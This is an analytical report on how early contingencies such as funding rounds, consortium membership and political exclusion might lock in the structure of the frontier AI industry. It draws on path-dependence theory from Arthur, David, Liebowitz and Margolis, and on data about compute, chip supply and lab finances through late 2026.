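# How early contingencies could lock in the structure of frontier AI

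## The question and who controls frontier AI in late 2026

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date and the firms able to build them. In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the strongest publicly released models, and several Chinese labs are some months behind. Parts of the labs' supply chain are controlled by even fewer firms. A handful of cloud companies own most of the computers, one company designs most of the chips, another manufactures most of the advanced ones, and a single Dutch firm builds the machines that print them. The US and Chinese governments have a large say in who may buy from whom.

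The structure of frontier AI is who holds the controlling positions in each of these stages, or layers. The present holders may have won their positions by being cheaper or better, but some may owe them to early accidents, such as an investor who agreed to fund a firm in a lean year, a research partnership that admitted one firm and refused another, or a government that shut out a competitor. If such accidents did matter, a further question is whether their effects can last for decades.

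### What a frontier model needs and who supplies it

A company that wants to build a frontier model needs chips, data centres, researchers, a lot of money, and permission. Chips and data centres together are usually called "compute". Anthropic told investors in its October 2026 IPO prospectus that its models depend on access to "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". Compute was also its largest operating expense in the second quarter of 2026, at $5.6 billion against revenue of $11.6 billion, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

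Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, measures compute in units of one Nvidia H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute of five large developers at the end of 2025, covering research, training and running finished models for users.

| Lab | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
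|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google overlap so much that their order is close to a guess. The figures are also a year old, and OpenAI's compute grew roughly seventeenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025.

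No Chinese lab is in the table. The leading Chinese labs include Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and they have released many open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that share had been falling. The estimate understates the compute they have been able to use, because it leaves out smuggled chips and compute rented abroad.

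Most labs do not own their computers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab mainly use their parent companies' computers. Epoch AI estimates that five firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Much of this capacity goes to other work, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's share of the world total at 10 to 15%, and thinks the top labs together probably used less than half.

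The cloud providers Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell compute to Anthropic, but they also compete with it, own part of it and buy its models. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" when supply runs short. Fortune (2026) estimated in June that Amazon's stake in Anthropic was in the mid-to-high teens in percentage terms. Anthropic has begun to reduce its dependence on the three companies. It also rents compute from SpaceX and has signed leases worth $125.2 billion over five years for data centres that its partners will build and manage on its behalf.

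Nvidia leads in chip design, with revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres. The other large designers are Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei. Together, the five account for the large majority of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Google is the most independent of the big buyers. It owned more compute than anyone else at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI attributes to the chips Google designs for itself.

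Taiwan's TSMC manufactures chips that other companies design. It held a record 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung held 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4% in the same ranking, as 蘇 (2026) reported in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*. These shares cover chips of every kind, so they are only a rough guide to AI chips, though demand for AI servers kept TSMC's most advanced production lines full. Suppliers told Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, that TSMC has become more open about using its bargaining power. TSMC in turn depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only seller of machines for EUV lithography, which uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuit patterns. Customers have already reserved all of ASML's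 EUV machines through 2028, according to Sirois (2026), in *Chinese Competitors Aren't Eroding ASML's EUV Core Monopoly*.

Money and researchers are harder to assign to a holder. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) estimates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion, still has $131 billion of it, and has compute commitments of roughly $800 billion. Forlini's total for the commitments is lower, at $542 billion to $567 billion. The two may differ in what they count, since adding the data centre leases and the SpaceX contracts (up to $120.5 billion) to Forlini's figure gives about $800 billion. Either total is far more than Anthropic has, so the company is relying on future revenue and future investors. Researchers are the most mobile input because they can resign and join or start a rival.

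Building frontier AI requires several kinds of permission. A data centre needs a site, a building permit and a power connection, and local opposition is growing in the United States. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* distinguishes capacity that a lab has under contract from capacity that has its power and permits. The US government restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so Nvidia and AMD designed weaker chips for Chinese customers. The Chinese government can discourage its companies from buying foreign chips or forbid them to, and it backs domestic suppliers.

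### Path dependence, early contingency and lock-in

The economic historian Douglas Puffert defines path dependence as the dependence of economic outcomes on the path of earlier outcomes, not simply on current conditions. Today's costs, technology and tastes are then not enough to explain present outcomes. His standard example is the width of railway track. Over half of the world's railway routes use a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, although most engineers have preferred a broader one. George Stephenson, the British engineer behind the early railways, had worked with that gauge on coal tramways near Newcastle and kept using it.

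An early contingency is an event near the start of an industry that could easily have gone another way and was not decided by cost or quality. Stephenson's choice of employer is an example. The economist W. Brian Arthur, who developed much of the theory, called such things "small events" and treated them as random. In the AI industry, many of these events were deliberate policies, so they are accidents only in a looser sense. A minister's decision to bar a foreign company from a market is not random, but it is still a contingency for the industry if another minister, or the same one a year later, might well have decided differently for reasons unrelated to the company's products.

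Contingency and path dependence are separate ideas. Many early accidents in an industry have no lasting effect, and path dependence is the property that allows others to matter later.

Lock-in is the more awkward term, because two groups of writers use it differently. Arthur and the economic historian Paul David use it for a market that has settled into a stable equilibrium, where one standard or supplier has won and the participants have no workable way of moving together to another. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) ask whether artificial general intelligence, AI able to do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a given person, could let institutions hold to fixed goals for millions of years. In their usage, a feature of the future becomes locked in when uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run drops sharply. If independent groups set off to settle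 space in different directions, so that nobody could ever coordinate them again, that would count as lock-in, even though each group might go on changing.

They reject an alternative definition from the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), under which lock-in means that key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. Their objection, in effect, is that this doesn't specify who is unable to change them or what options those people have. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) makes a related objection, that defining lock-in as a situation nobody can leave excludes cases where powerful people could change the arrangement at any time but prefer to keep it.

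The economists' sense of lock-in is the one that suits an industry, with some changes. Here, lock-in means that a change in who holds a position has become unlikely for a stated period, because change costs too much or because those in power prevent it. Including prevention by those in power answers Forethought's complaint. The period matters because TSMC's position, for example, might well be secure for five years but wide open over thirty. This report does not consider lock-in over millions of years.

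### Three kinds of contingency and three explanations

The contingencies that matter most for frontier AI fall into three categories. Funding decisions determine who gets money, when and on what terms, at a stage when few people are offering any. Consortium membership determines who belongs to a group of firms or states that shares research, access or rules and chooses its own members. Political exclusion is a government's refusal to let a firm or country join, buy, sell or license, on grounds other than price or quality. The categories overlap, since a government may also decide who joins a consortium. In each category, someone made a choice on a known date about something a firm could not do without, so it is possible to ask what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

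One explanation for an industry's structure is that the effects of early accidents persist, usually because of increasing returns. This means that the more people use or fund an option, the better or cheaper it becomes relative to its rivals. A lab that raises money early can buy compute, train a stronger model, win customers and use that success to raise more money. An equally talented rival that missed the first round starts each later round further behind.

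On another account, competition corrects the accident. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue that people can foresee a bad outcome and have good reasons to prevent it. The owner of a better product can sell it below cost until enough people have adopted it, then raise the price to recover the loss. An investor can back the firm that the consortium turned away. Market correction consists of entry, investment, pricing and imitation of this sort. Liebowitz and Margolis conclude that if an inferior outcome survives all of these, repairing it would probably have cost more than the gain. They doubt that remediable inefficiency, which people could still repair for less than they would gain, lasts long. In AI, the large amount of compute outside the top labs supports their view, because a newcomer with money can rent it.

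It is also possible that no early accident mattered much and the leaders would have won anyway. Google had data centres, researchers, its own chips and a very profitable business before anyone talked about frontier models. Talent gathers in a few places, and a layer of the industry that requires hundreds of billions of dollars would have few companies whatever happened earlier. On this account, frontier AI is what Puffert calls path-independent, meaning that it reaches the same outcome whatever the order of events.

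The explanations can each be right about a different layer. They can also be right about the same layer, because how many firms there are and which firms they are are separate questions. The cost of EUV machines might guarantee that only one or two companies ever sell them, while an accident determines which companies those are. Arguments about path dependence have tended to focus on whether the outcome was inefficient. Puffert points out that this leaves out who wins and who loses, which is much of what people want to know about AI.

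### Three tests

Three questions apply to every case, whether it comes from the history of lithography or from last year's funding rounds.

An early event counts as a contingency only if it could easily have gone otherwise, which separates this account from the view that the leaders would have won regardless. Good evidence includes a close vote, a rival bid that nearly succeeded, or records showing that the people in charge were undecided. Large consequences are not evidence that a decision was close. Hindsight can make an event look more or less contingent than it was, since a winner's rise tends to look inevitable afterward and founders enjoy telling stories about how nearly they failed.

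Path dependence requires an effect to outlast its cause. If a ban keeps a company out of a market for ten years, that shows only that the ban works. It becomes path dependence if the ban ends and the company still cannot get back in. This can be tested only after the cause has stopped, which in AI has often not happened, so some recent cases cannot be settled yet.

Showing that an early event locked in a firm's lead requires a mechanism that kept the effect in place. Without one, a firm that led early and leads now may just have performed well in both periods. David named three conditions that can hold an outcome in place: parts of a system that must fit one another, increasing returns, and investments that are hard to reverse. Such investments are a weak mechanism alone, because their influence ends when the equipment wears out. AI chips last only several years, and the stock grows so fast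 that the most recent two years of shipments make up most of it, as Epoch AI notes. An early stockpile of chips therefore could not explain a lead that lasted for decades. Something would have to renew the lead, such as customers, capital, know-how or a government's continuing favour.

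## Theory: how small early events can decide a market, and when they cannot

Increasing returns can sustain an early lead without further luck. In 1890, the English economist Alfred Marshall argued that in an industry where every firm's costs fall as it grows, one firm would end up with the whole market, probably whichever got a good start. He had no way to work out which firm that would be. Almost a century later, W. Brian Arthur addressed this problem by tracing the order in which customers arrive and treating that order as random. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns*, four leading journals turned his paper down over six years before one published it.

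### Two technologies and a queue of adopters

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines two new technologies, A and B, that do the same job and are about to replace an old one. People choose between them one at a time, each when their old equipment wears out, and keep their choice for good. Half of the adopters are of type R, who initially prefer A, and half are of type S, who initially prefer B. Both types also care how many people have already chosen each technology, because makers learn from experience and later buyers get an improved version.

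An adopter's payoff, the value that person gets from a choice, is the sum of a fixed value for the technology and a feedback term that depends on how many people have already adopted it. Type R gets aR + r·nA from technology A and bR + r·nB from technology B, where nA and nB are the numbers of earlier adopters and aR is larger than bR. Type S gets aS + s·nA or bS + s·nB, where bS is larger than aS. The strength of the feedback is r for type R and s for type S. Nobody owns either technology, nobody can wait, and nobody gains from choices that other people make later. Arthur adopted these restrictions to keep the mathematics simple, and his critics later focused on them.

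An outside observer knows every payoff but does not know the order in which the two types arrive. Arthur defines "historical small events" as whatever lies beyond such an observer's knowledge, so a small event need not be an accident. An investor's carefully considered decision counts if nobody outside the room could have predicted it.

Puffert gives payoffs adapted from Arthur's own example:

| Earlier adopters of that technology | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
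|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type R choosing A | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| Type R choosing B | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| Type S choosing A | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| Type S choosing B | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |

Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its payoff. Type R starts out preferring A by 2 points, so B must be 20 adoptions ahead before a type-R adopter values the two equally. Likewise, A must be 20 ahead before a type-S adopter does. Suppose anyone facing a tie picks the technology in the lead.

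Until one technology is 20 adoptions ahead, type R chooses A and type S chooses B, so A's lead rises or falls by one with each arrival, like a coin toss. Chance eventually puts one technology 20 ahead. From then on both types choose it, and its market share climbs towards 100%. This process is called a random walk between absorbing barriers, because the lead moves at random until one technology is 20 ahead, and after that the lead can never shrink.

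The odds come from the gambler's ruin problem, in which two players bet until one is broke. A's chance of winning is the distance from the current lead to B's barrier, divided by the distance between the two barriers. The average number of adoptions before lock-in is the product of the distances from the current lead to each barrier. From an even start, with each barrier 20 adoptions away, A's chance is 20/40, or 50%, and lock-in takes 20 × 20 = 400 adoptions on average. A few very long contests raise that average, and about half of such markets lock in within roughly 300 adoptions.

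If A starts with a lead of 10 adoptions, the lead is 10 away from A's barrier and 30 away from B's, so A's chance of winning rises to 30/40, or 75%. Those ten early customers change the payoff from A by only one point, but they halve B's chance of winning. Ten customers who arrive after lock-in would not affect which product wins, even if the market goes on to serve millions.

Market shares give little warning that a contest is nearly over. If lock-in happens at the 400th adoption, the totals are 210 and 190, so the winning technology has only 52.5% of the market at that point.

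The two barriers can be at different distances. If type S preferred B by only 1 point, a lead of 10 would be enough to win those adopters over to A, and A's chance from an even start would be two in three. In general, this chance is s(aR − bR) / [s(aR − bR) + r(bS − aS)]. Arthur's 1983 paper prints this formula with the two terms exchanged, which gives B's chance.

### How strong the feedback has to be

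Suppose each earlier adopter adds 0.05 to the payoff, half as much as before. The barriers move out to 40, and the average wait rises to 1,600 adoptions. The same head start of ten early customers now raises A's chance from 50% to only 62.5%. Weaker feedback still ends in lock-in, but the process takes longer and depends less on early luck.

Luck also counts for less when more people prefer one of the technologies. The mathematical note *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives the formula for unequal numbers of each type. If 55% of adopters are type R, who prefer A, and the barriers are back at 20, A wins 98% of the time from an even start. A still wins 87% of the time if B has a ten-adoption head start. But if the feedback is four times as strong, the barriers are only 5 adoptions away, and A's chance from an even start drops to 73% because the market locks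 in before the majority's preference has had much effect.

This result implies that an early contingency can decide the position of an AI lab or chip company only if the feedback from increasing returns is strong compared with the underlying difference between the rivals, and the event comes while the contest is still open. Evidence of increasing returns alone is therefore not enough to show that an early contingency decided the outcome. A funding round might settle a contest between two well-matched labs, but if most customers would have preferred one lab anyway, a round for its rival might only delay that lab's victory.

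### Where accidents average out

Some technologies become worse value as more people use them. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as engineers use up the best dam sites. In Arthur's model, a large enough lead then drives adopters away from the leading technology. If each earlier adopter subtracts 0.1 from the payoff, type R adopters stop choosing A once A is about 20 adoptions ahead, and everyone chooses B until the gap narrows. The lead therefore stays between two reflecting barriers, and an early accident has almost no lasting effect on market share. After 10,000 adoptions, a lead of 20 gives A 50.1% of the market.

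With constant returns, where earlier adoptions make no difference, there are no barriers. The lead wanders freely, but its typical size grows only with the square root of the number of adoptions. After 10,000 adoptions it is usually around 100, which gives the leader about 50.5% of the market. Arthur calls a process ergodic if different sequences of small events almost always lead to the same long-run shares. The process is ergodic under constant and diminishing returns but not under increasing returns.

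Increasing returns can also run out too early to cause lock-in. If the technologies in the table stopped improving after 10 adoptions, the follower could never fall more than 1 point behind. Each type prefers its favourite by 2 points, so both technologies would survive. Arthur allows for this case, which matters in any industry where learning slows down or knowledge leaks to competitors.

A market can settle at shares other than winner-takes-all or an even split. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, compares increasing returns to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose an urn starts with one red ball and one blue, and somebody repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The first draw moves the red share from one half to either two thirds or one third. Once the urn holds 100 balls, a draw moves the share by less than a percentage point.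 The shares eventually settle, and they can do so at any value, but the colour drawn first ends up with two thirds on average.

In this simple urn, the early draws set lasting shares but neither colour disappears, so the result is more like an industry with several large firms of unequal size than a monopoly. If the feedback is stronger, so that the leading colour is drawn more often than its share of the urn, one colour takes over. Arthur proved a theorem to that effect with the mathematicians Yuri Ermoliev and Yuri Kaniovski.

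The online notebook *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* (1995) lists a later model by Christian Borgs, Jennifer Chayes and colleagues, in which newcomers of varying quality keep arriving. Depending on how quality varies, the model has three phases: one that favors first movers, one that favors fitter newcomers, and one that rewards innovation. So a better latecomer can still succeed in a market with strong feedback.

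### What keeps people from switching back

Nobody in Arthur's model ever replaces a technology, so the model does not address switching back. Real customers do replace technologies, and David's three conditions for lock-in, which he illustrated with the QWERTY typewriter keyboard, explain why they so often choose the same kind again.

Technical interrelatedness means that parts owned by different people have to fit together. An office gets more use from a typewriter if the available typists know its layout, and typists gain more from learning the layout most offices use. Scale economies mean the whole system becomes cheaper per user as it spreads. David's third condition, the quasi-irreversibility of investment, means people cannot recover what they have put in, such as the months it takes to learn to type.

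As Puffert explains, hard-to-reverse investment makes switching costly, while the other two conditions prevent people from switching gradually. A railway that replaces worn-out track lays the same gauge again because the track must fit its existing wheels. Everyone could switch at once, but persuading many independent owners to do so also costs money.

David also noticed that typewriter makers could change a keyboard cheaply, but trained typists could not easily learn a new layout, so the makers adapted to the typists. This suggests looking for lock-in where change is hardest. In AI, that may be in engineers' know-how or in software written for one company's chips.

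An outside shock can still end this kind of lock-in. *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* (David, 2000) gives the example of American telecommunications, where the arrival of microwave transmission in the 1950s undermined the existing regulatory system and eventually contributed to the break-up of AT&T, the dominant telephone company.

### The objection from foresight and ownership

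Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have criticized both the evidence and the theory. Their 1990 article disputed the experiments behind the claim that QWERTY is a poor keyboard. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) argued that economists were using "path dependence" to mean three different things.

In first-degree path dependence, an early choice lasts but does no harm, as when somebody happens to part their hair on the left one day and goes on doing so for life. In second-degree path dependence, people come to regret the choice, but they could not have known better when they made it. Third-degree path dependence is remediable inefficiency: a better arrangement was feasible and somebody knew enough to choose it, but it did not come about. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two are common. They argue that only the third conflicts with standard economics and that nobody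 has documented a convincing case of it.

They take their standard of proof from the economist Oliver Williamson. Under this standard, a critic trying to show a market failure must identify a specific remedy whose benefits exceed all its costs, including the cost of administering it, rather than just point to an imaginary world with a better outcome.

Their main target is a second example of Arthur's, in which all adopters are alike.

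| Earlier adopters of that technology | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 10 | 16 | 22 | 28 |

The first adopter gets 10 from A and only 4 from B, so they choose A. That makes A even better for the second adopter, who also chooses it, as does everyone after. But if more than 61 people adopt, they would get more in total if they all chose B.

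The outcome in this example is inefficient, but it does not depend on accident, because identical adopters make the same choices in any order. The first table shows that a contingent outcome can be efficient. David's *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* argues more generally that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure.

Liebowitz and Margolis ask what the adopters are assumed to know. If they know the whole table, and each person's payoff depends on how many people eventually adopt, then everyone in a market of more than 30 people can see that B will be better. Each can also expect the others to see it, so they all choose B.

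Arthur intended each adopter's payoff to depend only on the number of earlier adopters. But late adopters then do best, so anyone who knows the payoff table would rather wait, and nobody would go first with either technology. Somebody must therefore reward the first adopters, and Liebowitz and Margolis argue that whoever does so has good reason to steer them to the better technology.

They illustrate this with two town sites, each of which becomes more profitable for firms as more firms settle there. A site's owner can offer the first firms cheap leases and recover the loss by charging higher rents later. The owner of the site that will eventually create more wealth can afford larger inducements and so should win. They calculate that, with 100 arrivals, the owner of site A could profitably spend up to 1,450 and the owner of site B up to 2,090. Their own method actually gives 1,750 for site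 B, but the ranking stays the same. For technologies, patents and copyrights play the role of land titles.

### What it costs to establish the better technology

The same table shows how large a subsidy it would take to correct the market. Suppose B has an owner and A does not, and payoffs rise smoothly, by 0.1 per adoption for A and 0.3 for B. The first adopter needs a subsidy of 6 points to choose B, the second 5.7, the third 5.4, and so on. After 20 adoptions of B, the two technologies are equally attractive and the subsidies total 63 points. If payoffs instead jump every ten adoptions, as Liebowitz and Margolis read the table, the total is 90.

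From then on B is worth more than A, so B's owner can start to charge. Ignoring interest, the owner breaks even with the 41st adopter and ends up 885 points ahead in a market of 100. The early losses could be financed by a company with profits from another business, by investors willing to wait for their money, or by a government, which might not need to recover the money from customers. The adopters would struggle to finance them, because those who gain most have not arrived yet.

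The sponsor is counting on the market growing beyond 41 adopters, on being able to stop others from copying B and selling it without the surcharge, and, most importantly, on B improving at the expected rate. If B improves at half that rate, the subsidies total 123 points and the sponsor breaks even with the 81st adopter. If it improves by only 0.1 per adoption, they total 183 points and the sponsor breaks even with the 121st. If it does not improve at all, the sponsor must keep paying 6 points to every adopter.

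Delay also increases the subsidy needed. Once 50 people have adopted A, a sponsor needs about 207 points to win every later adopter until B no longer needs a subsidy. Once 100 have adopted A, the sponsor needs about 435. This fits Arthur's advice to governments that an early push can be effective but a small subsidy after lock-in achieves nothing. He also warned against trying to keep two increasing-returns technologies in balance by subsidising the one that has fallen behind, because a small subsidy will not revive it and a large one may drive out the other.

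Ownership can also establish the worse technology. In a market of only 50 people, adopters would get a total of 622.5 points from A and 567.5 from B. But if nobody owns A, B's owner can make a profit of 67.5 points by subsidising the early adopters and charging the later ones. An owner of A could have outbid B's owner, so this mistake depends on A having no sponsor. Sponsorship therefore corrects the market best when every technology has a sponsor and the sponsors can raise money on similar terms. In a young industry, early funding decisions determine which technologies have sponsors.

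### How much anyone can foresee

Liebowitz and Margolis's argument works only if someone knows the later payoffs early on. Their opponents reply that nobody does in the cases they have in mind. In his 1994 *Foreword* to Arthur's collected papers, quoted by Puffert, Kenneth Arrow confined the theory to cases where "expectations are based on limited information". In such cases, suppliers and adopters may all believe that A will remain better and discover otherwise only after lock-in.

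In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, Farrell and Saloner (1985) used a formal model to show that the benefits of a common standard could trap an industry in an inferior one when firms had incomplete information, but not when they had complete information and identical preferences.

David accepts that the people who started these processes usually acted deliberately and for profit, but they thought about their own product and not about the larger system that others would build around it. Thomas Edison, for example, did not anticipate an efficient converter that would connect his direct-current electricity supply to distant users over alternating-current lines. In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, most such cases are second-degree path dependence. The two sides largely agree about what happened but disagree about whether an error nobody could have foreseen should count as a failure.

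David also objects to the definition. Third-degree path dependence requires people to stay in a bad situation even though they could all gain by leaving, after paying every cost of the move. Rational people would leave, so the definition excludes almost every case. He would also count money spent on correcting a bad outcome as a cost of path dependence. In the example, a sponsor might sensibly pay 207 points to establish B after 50 people have adopted A, and the outcome would then look efficient. But establishing B at the start would have cost 63 points, and the other 144 are a consequence of the market's path.

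It is also not enough to look at what private firms can repair, because a government might be able to correct an outcome that no firm could profitably correct. Doing so could still cost more than it is worth. David points out that Williamson distinguished remedies that private parties can arrange from those that need a government, a distinction that Liebowitz and Margolis leave out.

Liebowitz and Margolis make a strong point, though, that nobody can prove or refute a claim about how good a neglected technology would have become, because nobody can know what engineers would have learned by developing it. Some writers suggest, for example, that electric cars would now be better than petrol cars if companies had spent the twentieth century improving them. The same difficulty affects any argument that a firm that missed a funding round, or was shut out by a government, would otherwise have caught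 up with the leader. Direct evidence of what the firm could do at the time, such as working prototypes or competitive bids, is much stronger than speculation about where it would be now.

Foresight does not always favour the better technology, either. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, found that rational expectations about later adopters' choices can make lock-in more likely. If adopters in the first table also gain from people who join after them, type-S adopters who expect A to win will switch before its lead reaches 20, so a smaller accident is enough to decide the market. Investors can similarly help make their expectations come true by funding the AI lab they expect others to fund.

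Given this lack of foresight, David suggests that governments delay irreversible commitments and first spend money on learning more, for as long as the information is likely to be worth the wait. He does not recommend that they pick winners, since officials know no more than firms do.

### Who wins when neither is better

The dispute over efficiency matters less when the question is who controls an industry. In the first table, the total payoff is the same whether A or B wins, as long as the two types are equally numerous. Liebowitz and Margolis would call this first-degree path dependence and see no harm in it. But each type-S adopter is 2 points worse off if A wins. If the technologies have owners, chance decides which owner gets the whole market and which gets nothing.

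Puffert objects that the three degrees of path dependence rank outcomes only by efficiency. David adds that owners and employees have an obvious interest in who wins, and that an industry's structure may affect how much innovation comes later. Firms can plan carefully and spend heavily to win and still not control the result, so their foresight does not remove path dependence.

Market correction is also likely to be weaker when the two technologies are equally good. In Liebowitz and Margolis's story of the two towns, the owner of the better site wins because that site will create more wealth, which lets its owner bid more. With equally good technologies, B's owner would gain no more from taking the market than A's owner would lose, and A's owner is already ahead.

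A challenger has the best chance of reversing lock-in soon after it happens. Suppose A has just reached its lead of 20 in the first table. B's owner could pay adopters to choose B until B was 20 ahead, which would cost about 41 points on average if A's owner did nothing. With A 100 ahead, it would cost about 525. So a rich and determined rival can still reverse an accidental lead soon after lock-in, and Liebowitz and Margolis are right that the model leaves out such a rival. But A's owner can also offer subsidies, and needs smaller ones because customers already get more from A.

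Suppose two AI labs are equally capable, but one gets funding a year earlier and goes on to dominate. Customers may get equally good models at the same price whichever lab wins, so an economist who looks only at efficiency would find nothing to fix. The timing of the funding would still have determined who sets the terms of access, who decides when a model is safe to release, and which government has jurisdiction over the dominant firm. Investors would have little reason to fund the other lab, since it would offer customers nothing better. Its most likely backers would be large buyers who do not want to depend on one supplier, or a government that wants its own lab.

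## Economic models of AI: does a lead grow or shrink?

In Arthur's model, an early lead becomes permanent only if the feedback behind it is strong compared with the differences between the rivals. Economists and AI researchers have proposed five sources of such feedback in AI: the fixed cost of training, data from users, access to compute, the cost of switching suppliers, and AI that helps build the next AI. The last is the newest, and most arguments for a lasting lead now depend on it. Other forces help followers catch up.

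### Fixed costs and natural monopoly

When OpenAI was the clear market leader, Vipra and Korinek (2023) gave the standard argument for expecting concentration in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*. A lab pays for compute, data and researchers before it has anything to sell. They cite one estimate that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, cost more than $100 million to train. Each extra customer then costs relatively little to serve, so the average cost per customer falls as a lab adds customers, and a large lab can undercut a small one. They concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than several can. They expected intense competition among models behind the frontier.

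How much scale helps depends on the cost of serving each customer. Suppose two labs each spend $6 billion on developing a model, and one has 60 million customers while the other has 20 million. Development then costs the large lab $100 per customer and the small lab $300.

| Cost of serving one customer | Large lab's total cost per customer | Small lab's total cost per customer | Small lab's extra cost |
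|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $150 | $350 | 133% |
| $500 | $600 | $800 | 33% |

Models that reason at length before answering and agents that work for hours use far more compute per customer than the chatbots of 2023 did. This moves the industry towards the lower row, where scale still helps but a smaller lab with a better product could survive.

The number of competing developers also depends on the size of the market. *Power Couple?* (2026), a study of AI developers' investment in computing and renewable energy, includes a model of two competing developers in which only one remains if potential revenue is too small to support both. A fall in demand or investment could therefore remove labs that a boom had sustained, and the survivors might be those that had raised money just before the fall.

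Economists call a market contestable if newcomers can enter easily enough to keep even a monopolist in check. To judge whether an AI leader would be secure, Vipra and Korinek used a 2005 paper by Suarez and Lanzolla, which found that first-mover advantage depends on how fast the technology changes and how fast the market grows. In 2023, they thought language models improved in occasional jumps while the market was likely to grow quickly. To stay ahead under those conditions, the leader would have to keep spending on products, marketing and distribution, and its own researchers would have to make the next jump.

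They added that models able to improve themselves would make technical change "rapid and sustained". Only incumbents that invested even more, and in everything at once, would then gain durable advantages. That is closer to the situation in late 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, reports that the length of task AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly in software, and their length is the time a skilled person would need. At that pace a lab has to keep spending to hold its lead, so early access to investors may matter more than the date of its first product.

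So far, no monopoly has appeared. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, uses a standard concentration index on which a monopoly scores 10,000. Frontier model developers scored around 490 in 2025, about the same as 20 firms of equal size would. That score is based on the number of models released, so it weights minor and major releases equally and understates the leaders' position. The score for countries rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, as the United States and China moved further ahead of other countries. Fixed training costs should have increased concentration among firms as well as countries, so capital, talent and government policy are likelier explanations for the national pattern.

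### User data and switching costs

A lab can train its next AI model on what users type and how they respond. *Beyond Private or Public* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) includes this feedback in an economic model of competing labs, each with a stock of algorithms, data and compute. In this model, more users supply more data, which improves a lab's AI model and attracts more users, and the market can tip towards one lab.

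The strength of the loop depends on how easily one stock can replace another. If compute is a good substitute for data, a lab with few users can generate artificial training data instead. Vipra and Korinek point out that this uses more compute, so a lab that lacks data needs more chips. They judge user-data effects "relatively minor" compared with the savings from scale. Zhang and Zhang don't estimate the strength of the loop, so their model shows how user data could tip the market but not that it does. Some of the most useful data belongs to customers. A shoe manufacturer that adapts a model to its own records, for example, can take those records to another lab.

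Switching costs also protect a lead, by delaying the loss of customers to a better rival. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models a lab that sells software companies access to its AI while competing with them through its own application. The lab can disadvantage these companies without raising its price, for instance by giving them worse service. The model has only one lab, on the grounds that many business customers depend on a single supplier even when several exist. These customers have designed their software around one model's features, bought tools that work only with it, and accumulated data that is hard to move.

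The same paper describes a trend in the other direction. Companies increasingly put routing software between their applications and the AI, which lets them use models from several labs at once and replace one with another. Switching costs are therefore highest for products built closely around one model, and lower for work that any good model could do. Switching costs probably contribute to a lead mainly through revenue, because a lab that keeps its customers for an extra year after a rival overtakes it has another year's revenue to spend on catching up.

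### Compute

A lab with more chips can train better models, earn more from them and buy more chips. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek considered compute a significant barrier to entry, though mainly at the frontier. They thought the $1.2 billion that Microsoft had reportedly spent on a supercomputer for OpenAI was too little to deter entry for long. But they cited a projection that the computing cost of a single training run would exceed US GDP by 2036 if models kept growing at the same rate.

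Training runs have not followed that path. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan attributes most of the growth in capabilities in recent years to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods for turning compute into capability.

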